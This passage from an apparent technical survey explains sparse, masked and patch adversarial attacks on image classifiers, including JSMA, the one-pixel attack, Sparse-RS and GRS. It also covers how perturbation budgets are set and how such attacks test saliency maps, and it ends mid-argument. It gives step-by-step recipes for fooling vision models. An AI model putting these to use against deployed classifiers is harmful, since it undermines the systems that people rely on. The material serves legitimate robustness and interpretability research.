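Testing a saliency map requires attacks that leave most of the image unchanged, unlike those described so far, which spread a faint change over all of it. Some of these attacks search for the pixels to change, up to a limit of k, while others are restricted to a region that the tester fixes beforehand, such as the highest-scoring pixels of a map or a square patch.

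### Choosing pixels as well as values

An ℓ0 attack may change at most k pixels, each to any colour:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k

A pixel counts as changed if any of its three colour values differs from the original.

The problem is easy for a linear classifier. In the four-pixel example, every pixel starts at 0.5 and the margin is 0.6. Blackening x₁ lowers the margin by 2, whitening x₂ lowers it by 1, and blackening x₃ or x₄ lowers it by 0.5, so changing either x₁ or x₂ alone flips the label. For larger k, the attack changes the k pixels with the largest drops. As in the deletion test, each drop depends on both the pixel's weight and how far its value can still move.

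In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on which others have changed, so the k best single pixels may not form the best set. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible sets of 50 pixels, which is far too many to try, as Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) noted in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*. An attack also can't move gradually from one set to another, because the midpoint between two 50-pixel perturbations can change as many as 100 pixels, which exceeds the limit of 50.

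The changes are also large. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a colour value moves by at most 0.03, while an ℓ0 attack may move it all the way from 0 to 1. Gradients describe tiny changes, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a limit on how wrong they can be about a single pixel. Let g be the gradient of the margin at that pixel, v the change to its three colour values, and λ the fastest rate at which the gradient itself changes as the pixel moves. Then

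|true change in margin − g·v| ≤ λ‖v‖²/2

If a change is made 30 times smaller, its predicted effect also becomes 30 times smaller, but the limit on the prediction's error becomes 900 times smaller. Gradients therefore predict the effects of faint changes much more reliably than those of full changes of colour.

### Picking pixels by a saliency score

An early attack on a limited number of pixels used a saliency map to choose them. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), is a targeted attack that repeats three steps:

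1. Compute the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every class output with respect to every input value.
2. Turn it into a map that scores each input value by how much changing it would favour the target class.
3. Change the input with the highest score, and start again unless the network now predicts the target class or the attack has reached its limit.

*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) gives the score as −a·b if a is positive and b is negative, and zero otherwise, where a is the derivative of the target class's output with respect to one pixel and b is the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs with respect to that pixel. A pixel with a high score could create evidence for the wrong class, but it need not support the class the network currently predicts.

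The condition on b rules out too many single pixels, so JSMA scores pixels in pairs. Suppose brightening one pixel has a = 3 and b = 1, and brightening another has a = 1 and b = −2. The first pixel scores zero on its own, but together they have a = 4 and b = −1, for a score of 4. (The condition on b matters only for raw class scores. With probabilities, b equals −a because they add up to one.) JSMA pushes both pixels of the best pair to full brightness, or both to black, and removes them from the search.

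On handwritten digits, JSMA made the classifier output the chosen class in 97 per cent of attempts and changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Its search through pairs of pixels takes much more computation on larger images, because a digit has about 307,000 pairs and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion.

Wiyatno and Xu built a variant that automatically chooses the class and the direction of each change. Their CIFAR-10 results show a tradeoff between the number of changes and their size. The attack changed 17.4 input values on average when it pushed each one to its limit. With steps of 0.1 and a cap of 0.5 on each change, it needed 23.3 values, but the Euclidean length of the perturbation fell from 2.16 to 0.54.

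Gradient masking also weakens JSMA. On a digit classifier trained with defensive distillation, standard JSMA succeeded on 0.1 per cent of images when it used the classifier's probabilities and on all of them when it used the raw scores.

### Finding pixels by trial and error

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan chose which pixels to change without using gradients. Their search starts with a random tenth of the image, tries a strong change at each pixel in turn, and keeps the pixels where the change most reduces the probability of the correct class. Later rounds try only pixels near the ones just changed. On ImageNet, the search changed about 0.5 per cent of the pixels on average.

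They then compared these pixels with the gradient saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues. The top tenth of the map contained just over 23 per cent of the attacked pixels, more than the 10 per cent expected by chance, but most of the attacked pixels lay outside it. This may be partly because the search stays close to its early choices and partly because the map describes only the effects of tiny changes.

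The smallest ℓ0 budget is one pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for that pixel by differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions. Each candidate has two coordinates and three colour values. The attack starts with 400 random candidates, combines them to make 400 new ones, and replaces each old candidate with its new counterpart if the new one works better. It needs only the classifier's probabilities.

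On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, changing one pixel made three networks misclassify 22.6, 35.2 and 31.4 per cent of the images they had classified correctly. The better-known figure of 68 per cent comes from a version of the test set with blurred, rotated and noisy copies, and it includes images the networks had already misclassified.

Su and colleagues argued that their result weakens Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, in which many tiny changes add up. But both findings can be true, because they concern different kinds of change. The single pixel changed a great deal, by an average of 123 to 158 levels out of 255 per colour channel in the experiments on the altered CIFAR-10 images and on ImageNet.

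The success of a one-pixel attack depends on the pixel's approximate position. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) took successful attacks and applied the same colour change elsewhere in the image. The change worked at a random pixel 3.1 per cent of the time on one network and 4.9 per cent on another. At one of the eight neighbouring pixels, it worked 31.3 and 33.1 per cent of the time. Convolutional networks process small overlapping patches of an image, and Vargas and Su concluded that the weakness lies in a patch rather than a particular pixel. A saliency map that marks a neighbouring pixel would be almost right, even though a strict pixel-by-pixel comparison would count it as a miss.

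### Replacing the pixel count with a smoother measure

Gradient methods cannot directly minimise the number of changed pixels, because each pixel's contribution to the count jumps from 0 to 1 at the slightest change. One solution is to minimise a different quantity that also favours changing few pixels.

*SparseFool* (2018) extends DeepFool by minimising the total absolute change at each step instead of its Euclidean length. In the four-pixel example, it lowers x₁ alone by 0.15, which is half the total change in the ℓ∞ attack. If x₁ reached its limit before the label flipped, SparseFool would then change the pixel with the next-largest weight.

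According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), SparseFool changed 2.9 times fewer pixels than JSMA on handwritten digits and ran 4.7 times faster. On ImageNet, it changed 0.21 per cent of the pixels on average, about 105 in an image of 224 by 224, and took seven seconds per image. Changing the same number of randomly chosen values fooled far fewer images, so much of the attack's success came from where it made the changes.

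Newer methods approximate the count itself. σ-zero, the leading ℓ0 attack in *AttackBench*, minimises a smooth approximation of it. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use a related penalty in an attack called ATOS, which can also count groups of pixels:

penalty = Σ (1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖² / 2σ²))

The sum runs over groups G, and δ_G is the part of the perturbation inside group G. At σ = 0.1, a change of length 0.5 in a group adds almost exactly 1 to the penalty, while a change of length 0.01 adds 0.005. ATOS starts with a large σ, which makes the penalty easy to minimise, and then halves σ repeatedly. As σ shrinks, the penalty approaches the number of groups that contain any change.

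The definition of a group determines the shape of an ATOS attack. If each colour value is its own group, ATOS minimises the number of changed values, and if each pixel is a group, it minimises the number of changed pixels. On ResNet-152, an ImageNet network, the per-value version changed an average of 141 values in 131 pixels, while the per-pixel version changed 256 values in only 98 pixels. An "ℓ0" figure is therefore ambiguous unless the paper says whether it counts values or pixels. When the attack had to produce the least likely class instead of any wrong class, the per-pixel average rose from 98 pixels to 396.

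In untargeted attacks on ViT-S16, which uses the transformer architecture, the pixel version of ATOS did worse than two other attacks. It changed 211 pixels, compared with 142 for an older attack called GSA-SCAD and 170 for an ℓ0 version of PGD.

ATOS uses overlapping square windows as its groups to concentrate changes in one region. Once a pixel has been changed, changing its neighbour adds little to the penalty because the two share most of their windows, whereas distant pixels activate separate sets. On ResNet-152, this version changed more pixels than a competing attack, GSE (666 versus 558), but its changes touched fewer small windows (998 versus 1,392).

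Heshmati and colleagues regard such regions as explanations of which parts of an image are important to the network's output. As evidence, they measure how much of the perturbation falls on pixels that score highly in JSMA's saliency map. This assumes that the map is right and uses it to judge the attack, which is the reverse of testing a map with an attack. The two agree, but both come from gradients of the same network, so they could be misleading in the same way.

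### Attacks with a fixed number of pixels

An attack with a fixed limit of k pixels has to choose those pixels well but doesn't have to minimise their number. PGD₀, the ℓ0 version of PGD, takes a gradient step over the whole image and then keeps only the k largest pixel changes. Sparse-PGD gives every pixel an adjustable score that is used to decide whether to include it. It alternates gradient steps on these scores with steps on the colours, and redraws the set of pixels when progress stalls.

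Sparse-RS works by random search, like Square Attack. It swaps some of its k pixels for others chosen at random, sets each new colour value randomly to 0 or 1, and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS are each weaker on different networks. Sparse-RS was stronger on two CIFAR-10 networks trained on Sparse-PGD's own attacks. When changing 20 pixels, it left 35.2 and 61.4 per cent of images correctly classified, compared with 75.0 and 80.5 per cent for the better of Sparse-PGD's two versions. Sparse-PGD was stronger on XCiT, a robust transformer for ImageNet, where it left 30.5 per cent correctly classified when changing 50 pixels, compared with 40.3 per cent for Sparse-RS. Researchers usually address this by using sparse-AutoAttack, which runs two versions of Sparse-PGD as well as Sparse-RS and counts an image as successfully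 attacked if any of them succeeds.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two approaches in a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). GRS uses gradients to suggest which pixels to swap but checks every swap on the network before keeping it. It starts with k random pixels in random colours and then repeats these steps, up to 10,000 times in the experiments:

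1. Compute the gradient of the margin at the current image. While the margin is still large, use the gradient of cross-entropy instead.
2. For each unchanged pixel, predict how far the margin would fall if the pixel took its best colour. This "add score" is Σ max(−g(1 − x), gx), summed over the three colour channels, where g is the gradient and x the current value.
3. For each changed pixel, estimate how much its change is lowering the margin now. This is the "drop score".
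4. Draw some unchanged pixels to add, favouring high add scores, and the same number of changed pixels to drop, favouring low drop scores. Leave out any pixel that the search has already proposed since its last successful swap.
5. Set every colour value of the added pixels to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of the gradient favours, and give the dropped pixels their original colours back.
6. Run the network on the new image. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen and undo it otherwise.

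At the start, each swap involves 80 per cent of the k pixels, and late in the search only one or two.

For the four-pixel classifier, the add scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which exactly equal the drops in margin worked out above. In a real network the scores are only predictions of the drops, so GRS draws pixels at random, each with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel's score exceeds the average. For pixels to add, T is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above the average is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For pixels to drop, T is 1, and such a pixel is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn.

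The table shows the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each network still classified correctly after an attack on 50 pixels (0.1 per cent of the image). All the networks except the first had been trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks.

| Network | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Salman ResNet-18 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
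| Salman ResNet-50 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Wong ResNet-50 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| XCiT-S12 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

On the standard ResNet-50, GRS failed on 17.2 per cent of images when allowed to change 20 pixels, 3.3 per cent with 50 and 0.9 per cent with 100. In 17 of 18 main settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it, and in 8 it was significantly stronger. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network on which GRS failed on 6.4 per cent of images and sparse-AutoAttack on 4.7 per cent. GRS used less than half the computation that sparse-AutoAttack may need.

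Checking each proposed swap is the most important part of GRS's design. When GRS accepted every swap without checking, the share of images on which it failed to fool the standard ResNet-50 rose from 3.3 to 27.3 per cent.

### How well gradients rank single pixels

GRS relies on one of the two scores more than the other because of an experiment that also bears on saliency maps. In the experiment, a similar search was stopped before its 1,000th step, on images where it had not yet succeeded. Each pixel that the search had not changed was then changed on its own to the colour the gradient favoured, and the actual change in the margin was recorded. Each pixel that the search had changed was likewise restored on its own. The predicted ranking of pixels was then compared with the true one using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

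On the four robust ImageNet networks, the correlation was 0.63 to 0.65 for dropping pixels but only 0.06 to 0.12 for adding them. On the standard ResNet-50, it was 0.43 for dropping pixels and −0.17 for adding them, which is slightly worse than no information.

The highest add scores were especially unreliable. On the Salman ResNet-18, changing a pixel from the top 0.1 per cent should have lowered the margin by 0.074 on average, but it raised it by 0.020. On the Wong ResNet-50, it should have lowered the margin by 0.079, but it raised it by 0.053. The network was least linear at the pixels with the largest gradients, so those gradients changed most as the pixels were changed.

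Gradients did somewhat better on small images. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation for adding pixels was between 0.11 and 0.28. On one of them, the top 0.1 per cent lowered the margin by an average of 0.072, compared with a predicted 0.461. The correlations were negative on the two networks trained against Sparse-PGD (−0.24 and −0.17).

These numbers are a strong reason to doubt that the brightest pixels in a gradient saliency map are the ones whose replacement would matter most. They are not a direct test of such a map, because they come from images that an attack had already altered, and because the add score also takes into account how far each colour value can move. They also concern full changes of colour, so they provide little evidence about tests that move each value by 1/255.

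The results for GreedyPixel, another ℓ0 attack, support the same conclusion. It ranks pixels once, by their gradients on the original image, and sets their colours one at a time in that order. With a limit of 50 pixels, it can therefore change only the top 50 pixels of a gradient map. On the standard ResNet-50, it failed to flip the label for 42.2 per cent of images, compared with 3.3 per cent for GRS. So for many images, changing 50 pixels elsewhere would have flipped the label. The gap may overstate the fault of the ranking, because GreedyPixel also searches for colours less thoroughly than GRS.

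### Projected gradient descent inside a mask

To test a given map, the tester chooses the pixels and the attack looks only for the values. The list of permitted pixels is a mask M, with a 1 for every value that may change and a 0 for every value that may not. PGD needs only one alteration:

δ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( M ⊙ (δ⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ⁽ᵗ⁾, y))) )

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so any change outside the mask becomes zero at every step. The projection Π then enforces the limit ε and the valid colour range as before. A random starting perturbation must also be multiplied by M. The rest of the image stays unchanged and still contributes to the prediction.

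In the four-pixel example, an attack on x₁ and x₂ lowers the margin by 6ε and reaches the boundary at ε = 0.1. An attack on x₃ and x₄ lowers it by 2ε and reaches the boundary at ε = 0.3. An attack on all four pixels reaches it at ε = 0.075. Adding pixels to a mask never weakens the best attack, because the attack can leave the extra pixels unchanged. Two maps are therefore comparable only if their masks contain the same number of pixels.

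For a linear classifier, the tester could also run ordinary ℓ∞ PGD and erase the changes outside the mask at the end. In a deep network this gives a weaker attack, because each gradient after the first is computed on an image with changes all over it, most of which the tester will later erase.

The ℓ2 version divides the gradient by its length to get a step of fixed size, and it has to apply the mask before dividing. In the four-pixel example, the full gradient has length 4.69, but the part on x₃ and x₄ has length 1.41. Dividing first would make every step on those two pixels only 30 per cent as long as intended, and the attack might run out of steps before it succeeds.

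### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a connected region whose contents the attacker may replace completely. For an image x, a patch p and a mask M that covers the patch, the attacked image is

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

If the image and the patch's position are fixed, a patch attack is masked PGD with ε = 1, since each value in the patch can be anything from 0 to 1. An attacker without access to gradients can use the patch version of Sparse-RS.

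Brown and colleagues introduced a more general kind in 2017, a single patch that works on many images and in many positions. It solves

minimise over p: E[ L(A(p, x, l, r), t) ]

Here A pastes the patch into image x at location l after rotating and resizing it by r, and t is the target class. E is the average over randomly chosen images, locations, rotations and sizes. With cross-entropy as the loss, a low value means that the network gives the target class a high probability wherever the patch appears. The optimisation works as follows:

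1. Draw a batch of images and, for each one, a random location, rotation and size.
2. Paste the current patch into every image and compute the average loss for the target class.
3. Back-propagate through the network and the pasting operation to get the gradient for each value in the patch.
4. Take a step that lowers the loss, clip the patch to the valid colour range, and draw a new batch.

Vargas and Su describe how a patch made for the class "banana" makes a network classify pictures of other things as "banana". The patch can work from a corner of the picture, away from the object. Researchers also use patches to test saliency maps because they know exactly where the patch is.

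The same pixels can seem unimportant under a faint attack but important under a patch. In the four-pixel example, x₃ and x₄ have the lowest scores in the gradient map, and a faint attack on them needs twice the ε that an attack on x₁ alone needs to flip the label. But a black patch over x₃ and x₄ lowers the margin by 1, to −0.4, which flips the label.

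## How the perturbation budget is set

How important a group of pixels appears depends partly on how far an attack may change them. Robustness researchers set a budget so that the perturbation leaves the image's true label unchanged, which means a new prediction is a mistake by the classifier. They often also want the perturbation to be too faint for people to notice. Researchers testing saliency maps have borrowed these budgets for a different purpose.

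### Customary values

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set its leaderboard's budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. It took these values from earlier papers, on the understanding that no perturbation of that size should change the true label of an ordinary image. Mądry and colleagues, for example, had used 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in 2017. The ImageNet value is still standard. The four main classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) were all trained on attacks of 4/255.

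For ℓ0 attacks, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* sets the budget at 20 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet in its main comparisons. For a patch, the budget is a share of the image's area. A 50 by 50 pixel patch covers about 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 image. Neither budget limits how much a pixel's colour may change, so people can often see the change. The true label should still apply, but only because so little of the image is different.

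### Converting between norms

If an attack changes each of an image's n values by ε, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of ε√n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so an ε of 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. The table gives the greatest ℓ2 length that each budget permits. The lengths for pixel counts and patches are based on every changed pixel going from black to white or from white to black.

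| Images | Budget | Greatest ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | 0.5 in ℓ2 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | 20 pixels | 7.75 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 4/255 in ℓ∞ | 6.09 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 50 pixels | 12.25 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | patch of 50 by 50 | 86.60 |

The two customary budgets for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, are far from equivalent. Changing every value in an image by 8/255 produces a perturbation about 3.5 times as long as the ℓ2 budget allows. But the ℓ2 budget allows a larger change to a single colour value, up to 0.5, or about 127 levels out of 255, where the ℓ∞ budget allows 8. Turning one pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 length of √3, or 1.73, almost the same as changing every value in the image by 8/255.

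The ℓ2 length of a perturbation also depends on image size. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of 6.09 at 224 by 224 pixels and 8.12 at 299 by 299. An ℓ2 budget would therefore have to grow in proportion to the side of the image to allow the same change per value. ℓ∞ limits each value separately, so Croce and colleagues apply the same 4/255 to every ImageNet classifier, whatever its input size.

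*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a limit on the robustness of any rule that sorts all possible images of n by n pixels into classes. In every class but one, a perturbation can move almost every image into another class. The size needed grows no faster than √n in ℓ2 and n in ℓ0, and in ℓ∞ the limit does not depend on n. Since an image has n² pixels, the share of pixels that must change shrinks as images get larger. The proof also covers human labelling, which is another such rule. However, most possible images look like noise, so the result may not hold for photographs.

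### Whether the true label survives

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for perturbations of handwritten digits that change which digit people see. Researchers allow ℓ∞ budgets as large as 0.3 or 0.4 for these images. For each of 100 images, their program slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits, picked the one closest to the original, and used it to build a perturbation within the budget. People then labelled the results. An attack counted as successful if more than 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit.

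The program succeeded on 21 per cent of the digits at 0.3 and 37 per cent at 0.4. When the researchers made the changes by hand, they succeeded on 26 per cent at 0.3 and 88 per cent at 0.4. These results undermine some proofs of robustness. For one network, a proof guaranteed correct predictions on 87 per cent of test images under any perturbation up to 0.4, where "correct" meant matching the original label. The network's predictions matched people's labels on only 12 per cent of the handmade images, because its prediction stayed the same after the digit had changed.

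Those budgets are about ten times the customary one for CIFAR-10, which is 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues examined the customary budget in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained a network that still classified 73.71 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The three people's average accuracy on these images works out at about 64 per cent. If we assume that they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 per cent.

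Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid. For each, at most one of the four labellers chose the original class, and none did so with high confidence. On 39 per cent of the invalid images, most labellers made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's accuracy to 79.49 per cent.

Three researchers from one laboratory are a small sample. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same 2,629 images before the attack, so the perturbation didn't cause every error. Still, each person did at least 21 per cent worse on the attacked versions. An 8/255 change usually preserves the label of a CIFAR-10 image, but it can change what the picture shows.

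Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a similar effect at 8/255. A lecture audience mistook an attacked image of a house for a road and an attacked image of the sea for a mountain, as the classifier had. The demonstration used two chosen images and a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

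The network used to compute the perturbation matters as much as the budget. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports an experiment in which people sorted ImageNet photographs, perturbed by up to 30 in ℓ2 norm, into nine kinds of animal. Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 barely affected the answers. With perturbations computed on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90 per cent of the answers did not name the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance.

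People saw each photograph for only a fifth of a second, but viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference. The budget was a length of 30, about five times the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 4/255. Spread evenly, it would change each value by nearly 20 levels. The experiment shows that two perturbations of equal length can affect people very differently, but with a budget this large, it doesn't show that 4/255 changes the label of ImageNet photographs.

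### Whether people notice the change

People can notice a perturbation that is too small to mislead them. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds, some untouched and some attacked at 1, 2, 4 or 8/255. After seeing examples of both kinds, participants almost always missed changes of 1/255, but a majority noticed changes of 4/255 and over 80 per cent noticed changes of 8/255.

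In other experiments, people found perturbations within the same budgets much harder to see. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared face photographs side by side and could not tell those changed by 4/255 from the originals. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew they were looking for attacked images identified 27.4 per cent of them at 8/255 and 42 per cent at 16/255.

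The pattern of the perturbation explains at least part of the disagreement. In a second experiment in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, participants saw 40 images from four attacks, all with ε = 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84 per cent of the images from one attack and about 30 per cent of those from each of two others, so ε alone does not determine whether a change is visible.

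### Perceptual distances

Researchers have looked for measures that match human perception better than ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, but random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise. Croce and colleagues list several alternatives, including limits on how far an attack may shift or rotate the image, how much it may alter the colours, and how much it may change a neural network's internal representation of the image.

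Tramèr and colleagues imagine a perfect distance measure, one that always places two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. Anyone could then label a new picture correctly by copying the label of the closest labelled example. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Researchers can also set the budget by measuring people's responses. *StyleAT* (2026) does this for attacks that edit faces instead of adding faint noise. It asked 181 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, then limited its two attacks to the strengths at which people's accuracy had fallen to 33.2 per cent and 47 per cent. These limits are generous, since they allow many images in which people no longer recognise the person.

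### Choosing a budget to test a map

A saliency map explains the classifier's prediction, so a test of the map can use perturbations that change the true label. Hsieh and colleagues, for example, count an empty patch in a handwritten 7 as relevant because brightening it makes the digit resemble a 9. But the budget must still let the test distinguish good maps from bad ones.

In the four-pixel example, an attack on x₁ and x₂ reaches the decision boundary at ε = 0.1, and an attack on x₃ and x₄ reaches it at ε = 0.3. Neither attack flips the label at ε = 0.05, and both do at ε = 0.4, so only a budget between 0.1 and 0.3 can show that the first pair matters more. In a real network, no single range works for every image, because margins and gradients differ from image to image.

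Hsieh and colleagues search for the smallest perturbation inside the mask that flips the prediction, so they don't fix ε in advance. They run PGD for 100 steps within a given ℓ2 length and adjust that length by binary search, shortening it after a success and lengthening it after a failure. Nieradzik and colleagues instead attack the whole image at 1/255, then undo the changes in the order given by the map. A tester can also fix ε, attack inside each map's mask, and count how many predictions flip.

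#### Whole levels and rounding

Nieradzik and colleagues chose a budget of 1/255 because an 8-bit image file stores only whole levels from 0 to 255. They advise against ℓ2 attacks because these produce fractions of a level, which the file cannot store.

Rounding pixel values to whole levels can undo an attack. For the four-pixel classifier, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that flips the class is 0.075, or 19.1 levels. Rounding it to 19 levels leaves a margin of 0.004, so the attack needs 20 levels to succeed. On large images, rounding can remove the whole perturbation. For example, an ℓ2 length of 0.5 spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by a third of a level, which rounds to zero.

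Errors can also come from the scale on which ε is measured. Many networks subtract an average from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation. Hsieh and colleagues' ImageNet network divides by about 0.225, which makes any change to a colour value about 4.4 times as large numerically. An ε of 0.03 is therefore about eight of the 256 colour levels if measured before this step, but fewer than two if measured after it.

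A perturbation can also exceed its budget unnoticed. Fort found this error in the code of an attack published in 2024. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and the code applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of the change from the original image. The total change had reached about 30.5/255 by the fourth round and could grow to 160/255. A tester can catch such errors by rounding the final image, measuring its distance from the original and running the classifier on it again.

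#### When the budget is too small

An attack that never changes the prediction gives either no score or the same score for every saliency map. Nieradzik and colleagues skip the images on which their attack fails, but this excluded few images. On chest X-rays, FGSM at 1/255 succeeded on 95.8 per cent of images and PGD on all of them.

The same budget would be too small for other networks. When Redgrave and Czajka ran AutoAttack at 1/255, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels fell from 73.72 to 0.15 per cent. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images fell only from 91.67 to 39.15 per cent. After adversarial training, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 74.39 to 68.33 per cent, so the attack changed the predictions for about 8 per cent of the images that the network had classified correctly. A test that used only those images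 would judge each saliency map on a few images with unusually fragile predictions.

A small budget has even less effect when the attack is confined to a mask. In a linear classifier with weights of equal size, an ℓ∞ attack on 5 per cent of the values needs an ε 20 times as large as an attack on all of them to change the output by the same amount. Attacks that almost always succeed on whole images may therefore rarely work inside a small mask with the same budget.

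#### When the budget is too large

At ε = 1, a masked attack can set the pixels inside the mask to any value. It may then succeed by adding evidence for a new class, as the "banana" patch does, even if the original pixels there had no influence on the prediction. When this happens, bad saliency maps pass the test along with good ones.

Large changes also bring back the distribution shift that the attack was meant to avoid. Nieradzik and colleagues found that, as they undid the attack, the class probability rose less steadily at higher values of ε. They warn that even 4/255 and 8/255 can cause a shift. They defend 1/255 by pointing out that it alters the histogram of an image's colour values about as much as brightening the image by one level. But a histogram doesn't record where the values are in the image, and the effect of an adversarial perturbation depends on its spatial arrangement.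 An attacked image can therefore have a normal histogram and still produce unusual activity inside the network.

Searching for the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction does not remove the problem, because that perturbation may still be large if the mask contains only unimportant pixels. A bad saliency map is then scored on a heavily distorted image, while a good one is scored on an image close to the original.

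#### Masks of equal area

Since adding pixels to a mask never weakens the best attack, a map could do well by marking most of the image. Selecting every pixel above a fixed score would favour maps that give many pixels high scores. A rule based on the total score would favour maps that spread their scores over many pixels. For example, Redgrave and Czajka, who use masks to protect parts of an image during adversarial training, take the smallest set of values that accounts for half of the total gradient, which is small if a few values dominate and large if the gradient is spread out.

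Hsieh and colleagues compare saliency maps using masks of equal size. They rank an image's colour values by each map's scores and take the top 5 per cent, then the top 10 per cent, and so on up to 45 per cent. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the smallest mask has about 7,500 colour values and the largest about 67,700.

How much the larger mask helps depends on the norm. In the linear classifier with equal weights, an attack on 45 per cent of the values needs one-ninth of the ε that an attack on 5 per cent needs, but one-third of the ℓ2 length. The ℓ2 difference is smaller because a fixed ℓ2 budget allows three times as much change per value in the smaller mask, while a fixed ℓ∞ budget allows the same change per value in both. Comparing one map's top 5 per cent with another's top 45 per cent would therefore confuse the quality of the maps with the size of the masks.

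## Finding the smallest attack inside the highlighted pixels

Hsieh and colleagues' test compares two masked attacks on an image. One may change only the K pixels that a saliency map scores highest, and the other may change only the remaining pixels. For each attack, the tester looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction.

### The inside score and the outside score

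For any set of pixels S, Hsieh and colleagues define

ε(S) = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and δ = 0 outside S

where f gives the predicted class and y is the class predicted for the original image. They call this quantity Robustness-S. When S is the set of pixels that the map marks, ε(S) is the inside score. The same quantity for all the other pixels is the outside score. Their experiments measure both in ℓ2.

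The test assumes that perturbing the other pixels while the important ones stay fixed has a weaker influence on the prediction, so the outside score should be high. It also assumes that even a small perturbation of the important pixels can change the prediction when the rest stay fixed, so the inside score should be low.

In the four-pixel example, the margin is 0.6 and the weights are 4, −2, 1 and 1. The size of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation inside a mask is the margin divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights in the mask. This is 0.6/4 = 0.15 for the first pixel alone and 0.6/√6 ≈ 0.245 for the other three. At K = 2, a map that picks the last two pixels gets an inside score of 0.424 and an outside score of 0.134, and a map that picks the first two gets the same scores swapped.

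That symmetry holds for every linear classifier, because

1/ε(inside)² + 1/ε(outside)² = 1/ε(whole image)²

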